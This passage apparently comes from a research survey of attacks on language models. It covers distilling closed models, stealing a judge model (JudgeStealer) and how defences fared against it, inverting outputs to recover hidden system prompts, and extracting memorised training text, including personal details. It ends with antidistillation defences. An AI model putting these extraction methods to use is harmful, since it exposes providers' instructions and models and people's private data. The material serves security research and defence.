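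Some of the difference on Natural Questions may come from answer format. The benchmark requires an exact match, and the surrogate learned to reply in a few words from the narrow set but conversationally from the broad one. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the chat-style data conflicted with the benchmarks. They also think that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has, which fits the narrow result, since 6,000 answers can't cover many of the facts in the test.

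The surrogates learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time without imitation training and 81% of the time when trained on the most imitation data. A second reply from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best surrogate's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, apparently because they missed factual errors in confident, tidy answers. Style is easy to copy because nearly every reply demonstrates it, whereas a particular fact may appear in one reply or none. The surrogates also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

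A larger base model helped much more than additional imitation data. However, the largest base model had only 13 billion parameters, and Gudibande and colleagues tried only ordinary training on replies. Their result is good evidence that cheap, broad imitation didn't work in 2023, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit on distillation.

### Copying one skill

Attackers who wanted only one skill did better. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) targeted ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's ability to answer questions about a passage, using the SQuAD benchmark. For $50 in API fees, they trained a much smaller surrogate that gave exactly the target's answer 73% of the time (fidelity) and exactly the correct answer 75% of the time (accuracy). SQuAD suits this attack because the passage always contains the answer, so the surrogate needs to read well but doesn't need the target's factual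 knowledge. The result is not evidence that the surrogate would do well at other tasks.

Li and colleagues studied the extraction of specialised code abilities from GPT-3.5. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues queried the model with plain requests, with worked examples and with requests to reason step by step. They filtered out poor replies and used the rest to train CodeBERT and CodeT5. Both surrogates were already specialised in code, so they started with much of the relevant background. The study examined whether extraction was feasible within programming, not whether it transferred to other skills.

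Reasoning models later gave attackers more useful text, since a worked solution shows a procedure that may also solve similar problems. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training on a reasoning model's replies raised a small student's average score on mathematics and programming, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had seen no improvement in programming from broad imitation. The two studies also used different base models and prompts, so the reasoning text may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues tested only mathematics and programming, so their results don't show that a surrogate trained on reasoning improves at unrelated tasks.

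### Learning from near misses

Ordinary imitation trains a surrogate to raise the probability of the target's exact reply, but developers usually train chat models by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that people prefer. *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that this mismatch wastes queries, because a surrogate may memorise particular replies without learning which others would have been equally good.

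Their method, LoRD, has the surrogate write two replies of its own to each prompt. Suppose the task is translation and the surrogate produces drafts A and B. As training pulls the surrogate towards the target's translation, the log-probability of A rises by 0.3 and that of B by 0.1. LoRD treats A as the preferred reply, $y^+$, and B as the rejected one, $y^-$, on the theory that A lies closer to the target's reply, $y_T$. If the preferred draft doesn't pass certain thresholds, the target's reply takes its place. The surrogate then minimises

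$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_S(y^- \mid x)}{p_S(y^+ \mid x)} + \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{p_S(y^- \mid x)}{p_S(y_T \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

where $p_S(y \mid x)$ is the surrogate's probability for reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The first term favours the better draft over the worse one, and the second favours the target's reply over the worse draft. The clip function limits the size of the second term, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The attacker needs only one reply from the target per prompt, because the surrogate writes the drafts. When Liang and colleagues removed the second term, training didn't converge, so the method still depends on direct imitation.

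Theory gives only a weak reason to prefer LoRD over ordinary imitation. Liang and colleagues show that LoRD and reinforcement learning both raise the probability of preferred replies relative to rejected ones, but they argue that, with enough data, LoRD and ordinary imitation would converge on the same surrogate. A surrogate can reproduce the target's behaviour without repeating its training method, so any advantage of LoRD has to come from using fewer queries or generalising better from limited data.

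The experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo as the target and Llama 3 8B as the surrogate, with 16 queries for translation and 64 for the other tasks. The table gives accuracy for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and BLEU-4 for the rest. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Before | Ordinary imitation | LoRD | Target |
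|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| Finnish to English | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 | 25.2 |
| PIQA | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.8 |
| Questions to database queries (WikiSQL) | 8.1 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 24.4 |
| Data to sentences (E2E NLG) | 8.9 | 19.9 | 20.2 | 19.1 |
| Words to sentences (CommonGen) | 2.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Summaries of online posts (TLDR) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

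Ordinary imitation of the target produced most of the improvement. Beyond that, LoRD added 2.5 points on PIQA and 2.3 on Finnish, but little or nothing on summaries and on turning data or words into sentences. Its gain on WikiSQL was smaller than the spread between repeated training runs. LoRD's clearest advantage was that it needed fewer queries. On PIQA, it reached its best performance with 87% fewer queries than ordinary imitation needed. It also generally copied less of any watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider hides in generated text to help trace copies.

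In a test of safety behaviour, ordinary imitation and LoRD both made the surrogate less toxic, and LoRD usually had the larger effect. On one dataset, the toxicity score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 with ordinary imitation and to 6.5 with LoRD. On the other dataset, ordinary imitation reduced profanity but LoRD didn't.

Liang and colleagues also compared how the target and each surrogate ranked up to five likely next tokens, on both training and test prompts. With ordinary imitation, the rank correlation was 0.78 on training prompts but only 0.27 on test prompts. With LoRD, it fell from 0.88 to 0.64. The Llama model had a correlation of 0.68 on the test prompts before either method was applied, so by this measure both methods made the surrogate less like the target on new prompts. By KL divergence, however, which takes account of the probabilities themselves, both methods made it much more like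 the target, and by almost the same amount.

No training method made up for a surrogate's poor knowledge of a language. Liang and colleagues tested models from Meta's open OPT family, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. After training on the target's translations from Russian, the 30-billion-parameter model still did worse than a 1.3-billion-parameter model did on German. They conclude that a surrogate needs some grounding in a task before it can learn it from a target.

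### Copying a judge

In JudgeStealer, Sun and colleagues tried to copy a different skill, judging the quality of other models' replies. Developers use these judges to compare models and to provide rewards during training. A judge can score a reply, choose the better of two, or rank several. An attacker who wants all three kinds of judgement could query the target for each, but JudgeStealer collects only scores and derives the choices and rankings from them.

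If the target scores three replies to the same question 8, 6 and 6, the attacker can infer that the first beats each of the others and that the other two tie, which also gives the ranking. An attacker who uses 600 queries to get scores for three replies to each of 200 questions can therefore derive 600 pairwise comparisons and 200 rankings without further queries. Comparisons can't be converted back into scores, because knowing that one reply beats another doesn't reveal either score.

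Converting a surrogate's scores into comparisons or rankings is useful only if the target judges consistently. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons inferred from the target's scores agreed with its direct comparisons in 88.70% of cases on average, and that rankings inferred from its scores agreed with its direct rankings in 88.67%. Its direct comparisons and rankings agreed with each other in 94.95%. A surrogate that copied every score perfectly would therefore still disagree with about 11% of the target's direct comparisons. Smaller Qwen3 models were much less consistent, so the conversion works best on capable judges, which attackers are most likely to want.

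JudgeStealer chooses questions that differ from earlier ones, that leave the surrogate uncertain, or that reveal a bias towards longer replies or a particular position. It first trains the surrogate on scores, with partial credit for near misses, then on comparisons and rankings, and finally on all three together.

The paper's headline accuracies are 73.3% for scores, 87.0% for comparisons and 71.6% for rankings. All three come from one experiment, in which Qwen3-1.7B was trained to copy DeepSeek V4 Pro. The baseline is ordinary imitation on randomly chosen questions.

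| Judgement | Ordinary imitation | JudgeStealer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score from 1 to 10 | 28.0% | 54.0% |
| Score within one point | 56.0% | 73.3% |
| Comparison of two replies | 82.9% | 87.0% |
| Full ranking of three replies | 70.0% | 71.6% |

The 73.3% figure treats a score as correct if it is within one point of the target's. The average error was 1.33 points, so the scores outside that margin were off by more than four points on average. JudgeStealer therefore improved scoring substantially, though some scores were far off, and it improved ranking only a little.

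With GPT-5.4 as the target and a different set of questions, the same surrogate got 77.1% of comparisons and 63.5% of rankings right, and 59.1% of its scores were within one point. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary imitation sometimes did better than JudgeStealer at comparisons or rankings. JudgeStealer beat the other methods on UniRRM, a model built specifically to judge, with 83.6% of comparisons correct against 77.7% for the next best method. Larger surrogates generally did better, and Qwen3-32B got up to 90.7% of comparisons and 80.4% of rankings right.

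LoRD did worse than ordinary imitation in most of these experiments. Using Qwen3-1.7B against GPT-5.4, it reached 46.8% on comparisons, while ordinary imitation reached 56.3%. Sun and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and their main surrogates had under 2 billion parameters, while Liang and colleagues had judged 2.7 billion sufficient. A judgement is also only a few characters long, so the surrogate has little room to write two usefully different drafts. Still, LoRD's advantage on translation and reasoning evidently doesn't carry over to every task.

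Access to the target's explanations seems to have helped more than choosing the questions well. When GPT-5.4's outputs included explanations, ordinary imitation with Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.2% on comparisons and JudgeStealer reached 87.7%. Without explanations, JudgeStealer reached 77.1%. Asking for explanations may also have changed the target's judgements, so the two settings aren't perfectly comparable.

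### Which parts of JudgeStealer matter

Sun and colleagues removed the components one at a time, with GPT-5.4 as the target. The final round of training on all three kinds of judgement mattered most for scoring. Without it, the share of exact scores fell from 38.3% to 27.3% on one set of questions and from 36.1% to 24.0% on the other, because the surrogate lost some of its scoring ability while learning to compare and rank. Removing the partial credit for near misses lowered ranking accuracy by 3 to 4 points. Choosing questions at random lowered comparison accuracy by 4.3 points on one set and 1.3 on the other, and barely affected ranking.

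They also tested three defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Flagging users whose queries are unusually distributed | Test statistics of 0.937 and 0.924, above the alarm threshold of 0.922 |
| Retraining the target's output layer to hinder distillation | Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.5 points |
| Watermarking the target's output | Watermark scores of −0.22 and −0.26 in the surrogates, against a detection threshold of 4 |

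Sun and colleagues describe both statistics in the first test as clearly above the threshold, but one exceeded it by less than 0.002. A slightly stricter detector would have flagged that attacker, though it might also have flagged some honest customers.

The other two defences probably failed because a judge's output is so short. A provider can change many word choices in an essay without spoiling it, but changing a score from 7 to 4 makes the judge wrong. A score also contains too few tokens to carry much of a watermark. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same defences would work against someone copying long replies.

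### New formats, but one task

JudgeStealer shows transfer only between formats of one task, and most of that transfer comes from the attacker converting scores into comparisons. Sun and colleagues trained a surrogate on 600 scores alone and then asked it to compare replies. It agreed with GPT-5.4 in 17.1% of cases on one set of questions and 44.6% on the other. Guessing evenly among the three possible answers (first, second or tie) would give about 33%. The surrogate hadn't learned a general sense of quality that it could express in any format. It compared replies well only after the attacker trained it on the converted scores.

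Some evidence suggests that learning one judgement format helps with another. With the same number of queries, a surrogate trained with the full JudgeStealer method matched 38.3% of GPT-5.4's scores exactly, compared with 32.5% for one trained on scores alone. The match rate was still 37.4% without JudgeStealer's method of choosing questions and 36.5% without partial credit, so neither feature alone explains the difference. But the full method also trains for longer on judgements derived from the same scores, and Sun and colleagues don't separate the effect of this extra training from that of learning features of quality common to both formats.

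The instructions to the target also list the same six criteria in every format: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The questions all come from general collections of instructions. Sun and colleagues report no test of transfer between tasks. Such a test would train a surrogate on these judgements and check whether it also agreed with the target about something else, such as whether a proof is valid or a piece of code is secure.

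## Recovering hidden prompts and memorised training text

Sometimes an attacker wants a particular text rather than a copy of the model, such as a developer's hidden prompt or a passage the model memorised in training. Both affect what the model writes, so an attacker can try to recover them from its outputs.

### Training an inverter

To recover prompts, attackers mostly train a second model, called an inverter. The attacker collects many ordinary prompts, sends each prompt $x$ to the target and records the output $o(x)$. They then train the inverter to produce the prompt from the output, by maximising

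$$\sum_x \log p_I(x \mid o(x))$$

where $p_I$ is the probability the inverter gives to a text. Given an output whose prompt is hidden, the inverter then writes its best guess. The attacker doesn't need the target's weights, but does need its outputs, or those of a similar model, for a large number of known prompts.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language Model Inversion*. Their inverter reconstructs a prompt from the log-probabilities of every possible next token after it. They first checked how much information these predictions contain by replacing one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and measuring the effect on predictions further along. Far from the replaced word, the probabilities of likely tokens had almost stopped changing, but the full list of probabilities still differed in its fine detail. Much of the information about the earlier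 text was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

The inverter was T5-base, a small open model from Google with 222 million parameters. It exactly recovered 26.6% of new prompts from the same collection as its training data when the target was Llama 2 7B, and 23.4% when the target was the chat version. Many of the failures kept the form of the prompt but changed the names. For example, a question about whether Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* became one about Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

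Exact recovery is a strict standard, so researchers also report token F1, which measures how many tokens the guess and the original share. In one test the hidden prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" and the guess was "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" Counting words instead of tokens, the prompt has 8 words, the guess has 13, and they share 7. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the two texts, or 14/21, about 67%. This guess would be as useful to most attackers as the exact prompt.

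### The same goal through three channels

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, removed the need for log-probabilities. Their inverter reads 64 replies that the target generated from the same hidden prompt. The replies differ because the target samples tokens at random, and each may reveal something about the prompt that the others don't. The inverter processes each reply separately before combining them, so its memory use grows linearly with the number of replies.

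Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, returned to log-probabilities but recorded them at many steps of the reply instead of one. To make this practical, they used the same regularity as the output-layer attack, which means the full list can be replaced by about as many log-probabilities as the model's width. For Llama 2 7B, that is roughly 4,200 log-probabilities at each step instead of 32,000. After subtracting a reference token's value from the others, the attacker has the hidden state multiplied by an unknown matrix. The inverter can learn to work with this matrix because it is the same every time.

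The table compares the three methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, except in the last two rows, where researchers applied the trained inverter to a different model. "Familiar" prompts are new examples from the collection used for training.

| | All log-probabilities at one step (2023) | Text only (2024) | Compressed log-probabilities at 64 steps (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed per hidden prompt | 32,000 log-probabilities | 64 replies | About 270,000 log-probabilities |
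| Prompts used in training | 2 million | 30,000 | 2 million |
| Exact recovery, familiar prompts | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Exact recovery, programming prompts | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Exact recovery, requests to a chat assistant | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |
| Token F1, familiar prompts | 75.8% | 79.5% | 88.9% |
| Token F1 on Llama 2 13B | 43.6% | – | 47.4% |
| Token F1 on Mistral 7B Instruct | – | 61.0% | 37.7% |

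Inverters that read only text did about as well as those that read one full list of log-probabilities, and were trained on far less data. Reading log-probabilities over many generation steps more than doubled the rate of exact recovery. Nazir and colleagues attribute much of this gain to the fact that a chat model tends to paraphrase the prompt in its reply, and some parts of the prompt surface only after many tokens. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of the programming prompts exactly when it read 16 steps and 56.7% when it read 32.

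The method from Nazir and colleagues needs far fewer log-probabilities than the 2023 method for a single step, but its advantage over many steps is less clear than they suggest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has a vocabulary of 100,277, they estimate that their method would need about 4,600 log-probabilities per step and use fewer in total for up to 21 steps. For Llama 2, which has a smaller vocabulary, the advantage disappears after seven steps, and the 64 steps behind the best results take about eight times as many log-probabilities as the 2023 method. If an interface returned only the chosen token, the attacker would also have to search for each value with a logit bias. At ten calls per value, one full list for Llama 2 would take 320,000 calls, compared with 64 for the text-only attack. The text-only attack needs neither a logit bias nor log-probabilities, so it is the only one of the three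 that can still be used on most leading interfaces.

These recovery rates also depend on the test conditions. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the two older methods against Llama 2 7B Chat on eight sets of user prompts. They trained on 15,000 prompts from each set and gave the inverter the output of only one run per hidden prompt. Exact recovery averaged 4.0% for the text method and 0.05% for the log-probability method. These figures don't contradict the earlier ones, because the log-probability method was originally trained on two million prompts and the text method originally used 64 replies per hidden prompt. But they suggest that an attacker with limited data would do much worse than the earlier results.

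Ye and colleagues' method needed less training data. It uses the target model itself to write the guess and trains only a small component to supply the target's input. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 4.77 BLEU points, but it requires the target's weights, so it works only on open models. These include models that developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team also offer as web services.

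### New models and new kinds of prompt

The method for training an inverter carries over well between models, though a trained inverter may carry over to a different degree. Morris and colleagues trained separate inverters for several sizes of GPT-2, and the results differed by less than one BLEU point. Nazir and colleagues' inverter for Llama 3 Instruct recovered 32.6% of familiar prompts exactly, compared with 45.4% for the equivalent Llama 2 Chat inverter. They suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety and instruction training makes it harder to invert, though the two models differ in other ways.

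Trained inverters transfer less well, and how much accuracy they lose depends on which model output they read. When Zhang and colleagues applied their Llama 2 inverter to other models without retraining, token F1 fell from 79.5% to 61.5% for GPT-3.5, 61.0% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 57.7% for Gemma 2B. Exact recovery fell from 21.1% to between 6% and 9%. Nazir and colleagues tested transfer with an inverter that read 16 steps. Its token F1 started higher, at 84.2%, but fell to 37.7% on Mistral. It also did poorly on Llama 2 13B, even though that model is from the same family as its training target.

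Mistral's vocabulary differs from Llama 2's, so they translated its outputs by finding the Llama 2 hidden state that would come closest to producing the same log-probabilities for the tokens the two vocabularies share. They suggest that their inverter relies on features peculiar to one target, while an inverter that works from text has to learn more general ones. This is plausible, because two models can give similar answers while representing them internally in unrelated ways. The log-probabilities therefore help most against the model the attacker trained on and may be a disadvantage against any other.

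Changing the prompts reduced the text-only inverter's accuracy more than changing the model did. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on two new collections, real ChatGPT conversations and unusual machine-written instructions, token F1 fell to 29.5% and 36.0% respectively, and almost no guess was exact. A little fine-tuning on the new collections raised F1 to 42.9% and 65.8%.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the inverter as able to generalise, partly because its guesses had a cosine similarity above 80% to the original prompts. This measure compares numerical representations of the two prompts' meanings, and poor guesses can score highly on it. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5 guessed prompts from a few examples and scored 77.9%, although its token F1 was only 19.4% and none of its guesses was exact. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the original and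 the guess would probably produce similar outputs. They say that their method passes this test over 75% of the time on new collections, but without fine-tuning it did so on only one of the four, with results of 43.8%, 63.0%, 65.5% and 77.2%.

Unfamiliar prompts aren't always harder to recover. The 64-step inverter recovered more programming prompts exactly than familiar ones, perhaps because a reply to a programming request often restates the task. It did worst on chat-assistant requests from a dataset Anthropic collected to study helpful and harmless behaviour. Many of those requests are toxic, and a refusal may reveal little about the request.

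### Developers' hidden instructions

Most of the tests so far concerned short user requests, but attackers have more reason to want the system prompt, which contains a developer's hidden instructions. Attackers can still ask the product ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues used four questions about what the product was and how to use it, which together produced 64 short answers. They trained the inverter on 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real products.

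| Test | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| More prompts written by GPT-3.5 | 73.8% |
| Real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store | 37.6% |
| Prompts that assign the model a role | 28.8% |

The drop may come partly from style, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the training prompts and the prompts in the easiest test. Only 29 real prompts from the GPT Store remained for testing. Changing the target model while keeping the machine-written prompts had a smaller effect. Token F1 was 61.1% on GPT-4 and ranged from 52.6% to 74.5% on three large open models.

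Nazir and colleagues also found system prompts much harder to recover than user prompts. Their inverter reached 38.3% on role prompts and 34.1% on GPT Store prompts against Llama 2 Chat, and fine-tuning on 50 examples raised these to 50.7% and 43.7%. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs no training and only five text outputs.

An inverter cannot recover instructions that don't affect the outputs it is given. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. An attacker who never types that word will see only the historian's responses. Their inverter also writes about 200 tokens whatever the length of the original, so it condenses long prompts. The condensed version is enough to imitate a product, but someone looking for a password or an exact example from the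 prompt would probably not find it.

In 2023 Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to zero, so that the same request always gets the same reply. This now looks too optimistic for system prompts. Even at temperature zero, an attacker can get varied replies by asking different questions, and work on text-only inversion shows that such replies can reveal a prompt's general content.

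Asking a model for its hidden prompt generalises worse than inversion. Morris and colleagues tried 20 such requests, and the best one recovered 36.5% of familiar prompts exactly from the base Llama 2 7B, more than their inverter did. None of the requests recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version, which seems to have learned not to repeat its instructions. The inverter's success rate was only about three percentage points lower on the chat version than on the base model.

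### What twenty logits reveal about an image

Morris and colleagues' inverter needed nearly the whole list of probabilities and did badly with only the most likely tokens. An attacker who wants a few facts about a prompt may need much less. In *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with prompts that contained images. They showed a model a picture, asked for a one-word answer to whether the picture contained a certain object, and then tried to infer other facts about the picture from the logits of that word.

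Their main dataset was computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. For each property they trained a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each logit by a learned weight and adds up the results. The table shows how often the probe identified the colour of the object in the question.

| What the probe could read | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
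| Nothing (guessing) | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| The logits of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Only the 20 highest logits of each answer | 48% | 56% | 36% |
| About 70 to 80 high logits | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| The best of the model's hidden states | 85% | 81% | 78% |

With 70 to 80 logits, the probes did almost as well as with direct access to the model's internal state. This was true for all three models, which come from different developers.

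The figures overstate what an attacker would gain, because some questions named the object's colour. Probes were more accurate on properties the question mentioned, which an attacker who wrote the question would already know. But they also did better than guessing on properties the question left out. For instance, when the question was about a blue cylinder, the models' logits contained some information about its size.

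Much less information leaked about other objects in the picture. With 20 logits, the probes estimated the number of other objects with an average error of about 1.5, compared with 2.0 for guessing. They identified properties of those objects at most 57% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

The probes differ from text inversion mostly in how much information they try to recover. Choosing among eight colours takes three bits, while writing out an unknown sentence takes far more. The probes beat guessing after training on as few as 100 queries and improved little after about 5,000. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so they showed that the leak is common but not that a probe trained on one model would work on another.

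The paper lists Gemini and several OpenAI models as examples of interfaces that return 20 values. The newest Gemini models apparently return none, so the finding applies mainly to older models and to open models hosted by companies that switch the feature on.

### Testing for memorised text

A model can also reproduce text from its training data. To test for this, researchers split a training passage into an opening $p$ and a continuation $x$, then give the model the opening. If the model writes the continuation, the passage is *discoverably memorised*. This test requires access to the training data, so it suits an audit better than an attack. A passage is *extractable* if an attacker can get the model to produce it without already having the data.

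Chat models normally answer a request instead of continuing a passage. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that an unusual kind of request could make ChatGPT drop its chat style and produce text from its training data. Chat training had evidently hidden the memorised text without removing it. But the attack exploited a fault in how one model behaved, so its success is weak evidence that the same request would work on a model with different chat training. A provider could also block the request while leaving the memorised text in place.

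### Combining many attempts

Most studies of memorisation measure one model with one kind of prompt. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, argue that this underestimates the risk, because an attacker can vary the prompt and try several related models. They count a passage as recovered if any attempt succeeds. With models $G_1, \dots, G_k$ and ways of changing the prompt $F_1, \dots, F_r$, the passage counts when

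$$\max_{i,j} \mathbf{1}\left[\,G_i(F_j(p)) = x\,\right] = 1$$

where the bracketed test has the value 1 if the model's output matches the true continuation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker tests 100 passages on three models. Six passages come out at least once.

| Passage | Large model | Small model | Earlier version of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
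| C | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| F | No | No | Yes |

The large model recovers four passages and the other two models recover three each. Together, the three models recover six different passages, 1.5 times as many as the large model alone. The two weaker models together recover five, which is also more than the large model. The gain from combining models depends on how little their recovered passages overlap, which each model's average recovery rate doesn't show.

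More and colleagues measured these overlaps mainly on the Pythia models, whose developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. They used five sizes, from 1 to 12 billion parameters, and several checkpoints. They sampled 100,000 passages that every tested checkpoint had seen. By default, they gave each model 50 tokens and required the next 50 to match exactly.

Longer openings generally recovered more text, as earlier work had found. But some passages appeared only with shorter openings, so combining the results from all lengths recovered more than using only 500 tokens, the longest opening tested. Randomly removing tokens or adding meaningless characters made each attempt much less successful but still exposed some new passages. Overall, varying the prompt recovered over 20% more text.

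The same pattern held across model sizes. All five sizes recovered most of the extracted passages, but each also recovered some that no other did. Pythia 6.9B produced many that Pythia 12B did not, and leaving out the largest model hardly lowered the combined rate. Combining checkpoints gave the largest gain of any single kind of variation, raising recovery to more than 1.5 times that of one checkpoint. Varying prompt length and checkpoint gave similar results on OLMo, which has a different training set.

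Varying two things at once recovered two to three times as much text as the basic attack, and varying all three recovered still more, though with diminishing returns. The paper's claim that an attacker who combines variations doubles the risk refers to this kind of comparison. The basic attack may not be the strongest single attack, so the gain over the strongest one may be smaller.

More and colleagues picked 2,000 personal details from the training data, gave the models the text leading up to each one and checked whether the detail appeared in the next 100 tokens. The best single model recovered 22.2% of the details. Combining model sizes raised this to 31.0%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33.1%, gains of 40% and 49% over the best single model.

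Removing duplicate passages from the training data lowered recovery rates but didn't eliminate the advantage of combining attempts. Requiring exact matches also had a large effect on the totals. In a separate test with 500-token continuations, accepting near-copies that were at least 95% similar doubled the recovery rate.

A passage counts as recovered if any attempt succeeds, so adding attempts can never reduce the number of passages recovered. The experiments therefore show only how large the gain is.

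### The price of more attempts

Extra attempts also use more compute, so a fair comparison holds the compute budget fixed. More and colleagues assume that compute grows in proportion to model size and with the square of the opening's length. If a 100-token opening on the 1.4-billion-parameter model takes 1 unit of compute, a 200-token opening on that model takes 4, and a 500-token opening on the 12-billion-parameter model takes about 214.

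One study compared an attacker who buys the most expensive attack available with one who spends the same amount on the best combination of attacks. The combination always recovered more. But the study found it by comparing the recovery rates of all the combinations, which an attacker can measure only on passages they already have. A real attacker would have to choose a combination using known passages and hope it also worked well on unknown ones.

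### How much of this a real attacker could reach

Pythia offers 154 checkpoints for every model size, and varying the checkpoint helped most in the experiments. With closed models, this is also the hardest variation for an outsider to use, because the companies that sell access to them don't normally publish checkpoints from the middle of training. An attacker can download the checkpoints for a fully open family such as OLMo.

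More and colleagues suggest that successive releases could serve the same purpose, and count over eight major versions of ChatGPT and ten of Llama. These are a poor substitute for Pythia's checkpoints because developers retire old versions and change both the training data and the chat training between releases. A passage that was in only one version's training data can't be extracted from the others. More and colleagues acknowledge that models in the same family may not share all their training, and leave the effect to future work. Different sizes of one commercial model may have more training data in common, but outsiders usually can't check.

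Attackers can vary prompts much more easily than they can obtain checkpoints. More and colleagues report that in September 2024 even the cheapest paid tier allowed 500 requests a minute to GPT-4 and 3,500 to GPT-3.5, or about 720,000 and 5 million a day. An attacker could therefore make many attempts per passage through a closed interface. For such interfaces, however, the evidence supports the gain of about 20% better than the larger gains from checkpoints.

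The paper also reports a test on "closed-source models", but the model tested was Llama 2 70B, whose weights are public although its training data is not. The model had to pick the original passage from a book out of four options, three of them paraphrases, and the researchers used its choices to judge whether the book was in the training data. Combining passages of different lengths raised the F1 score of these judgements from 0.67 to 0.78. This shows that combining passages can help detect training data, but the model didn't have to reproduce any of it.

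### Whether more attempts produce more false positives

With enough attempts, a model might write the right continuation by chance. If each of $k$ independent attempts has a probability $q$ of a lucky match, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

For an exact match of 50 tokens, $q$ is negligible unless the passage is highly predictable, such as a list of consecutive numbers or a standard software licence. More and colleagues rely on citations for their case against false positives, including work by Yin and colleagues, who found that even optimised prompts can't draw out knowledge that a model lacks. A more direct check would be to run the same attacks on similar passages from outside the training data and subtract any matches.

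The test on personal information needs such a control more, because a short detail could appear by chance anywhere in 100 tokens, especially if it is a common surname or something the opening already hints at. If five independent models each had a 2% chance of guessing a detail, the chance that at least one would guess it would be 9.6%. Real models' guesses overlap, so the true increase would be smaller, but guessing could explain some of the rise from 22.2% to 31.0%.

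A real attacker has to pick out the genuine outputs without the true continuation to compare them with. In the example with 100 passages, the large model alone produces 100 outputs, of which four are genuine. All three models together produce 300, of which ten are genuine, covering six passages. Using all three models therefore recovers text from two more passages but lowers the share of genuine outputs from 4% to about 3.3%.

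They could keep only the continuations that two models agree on. That would keep A, B and C but discard D, E and F, including both passages that the extra models added. An auditor who holds the training data can count every passage in the union, but an attacker needs another way to recognise genuine text. Finding it on the web would work, but then the text would no longer be secret.

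## Adaptive attackers against defences that alter the output

A provider can withhold log-probabilities and reasoning traces, but it has to return some text, and text is enough for distillation. Several research groups have therefore tried to alter the text so that people can still use it but a surrogate trained on it learns little. They mostly tested these defences against attackers who don't adapt, and attackers who adapt even slightly do much better.

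### Antidistillation sampling

Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling (ADS) in 2025. The provider changes how the target draws each token, so that tokens likely to harm a surrogate's training come up more often. The provider doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so it uses a small open model as a proxy.

Libon and colleagues set out the procedure. The provider first calculates the gradient $g$ of the proxy's loss on a task it wants to protect, such as mathematics. This is the direction in which a change to the proxy's weights $\phi$ raises the loss fastest. Then, for each candidate token $y_t$, the provider compares the token's log-probability under two slightly altered copies of the proxy, one moved a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$ and the other moved the same distance against it:

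$$\hat{\Delta}(y_t) = \frac{\log p_{\phi + \epsilon g}(y_t) - \log p_{\phi - \epsilon g}(y_t)}{2\epsilon}$$

Training on a token moves a model's weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. If moving the weights along $g$ also makes the token more likely, training on it pushes them partly along $g$, which raises the loss. For a small training step of size $\eta$, the proxy's loss changes by about $\eta\,\hat{\Delta}(y_t)$, so a token with a positive score is harmful.

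The target then draws its next token from

$$\tilde{p}(y_t) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \log p_T(y_t) + \lambda\, \hat{\Delta}(y_t)\right)$$

where $p_T$ is the target's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary sampling.

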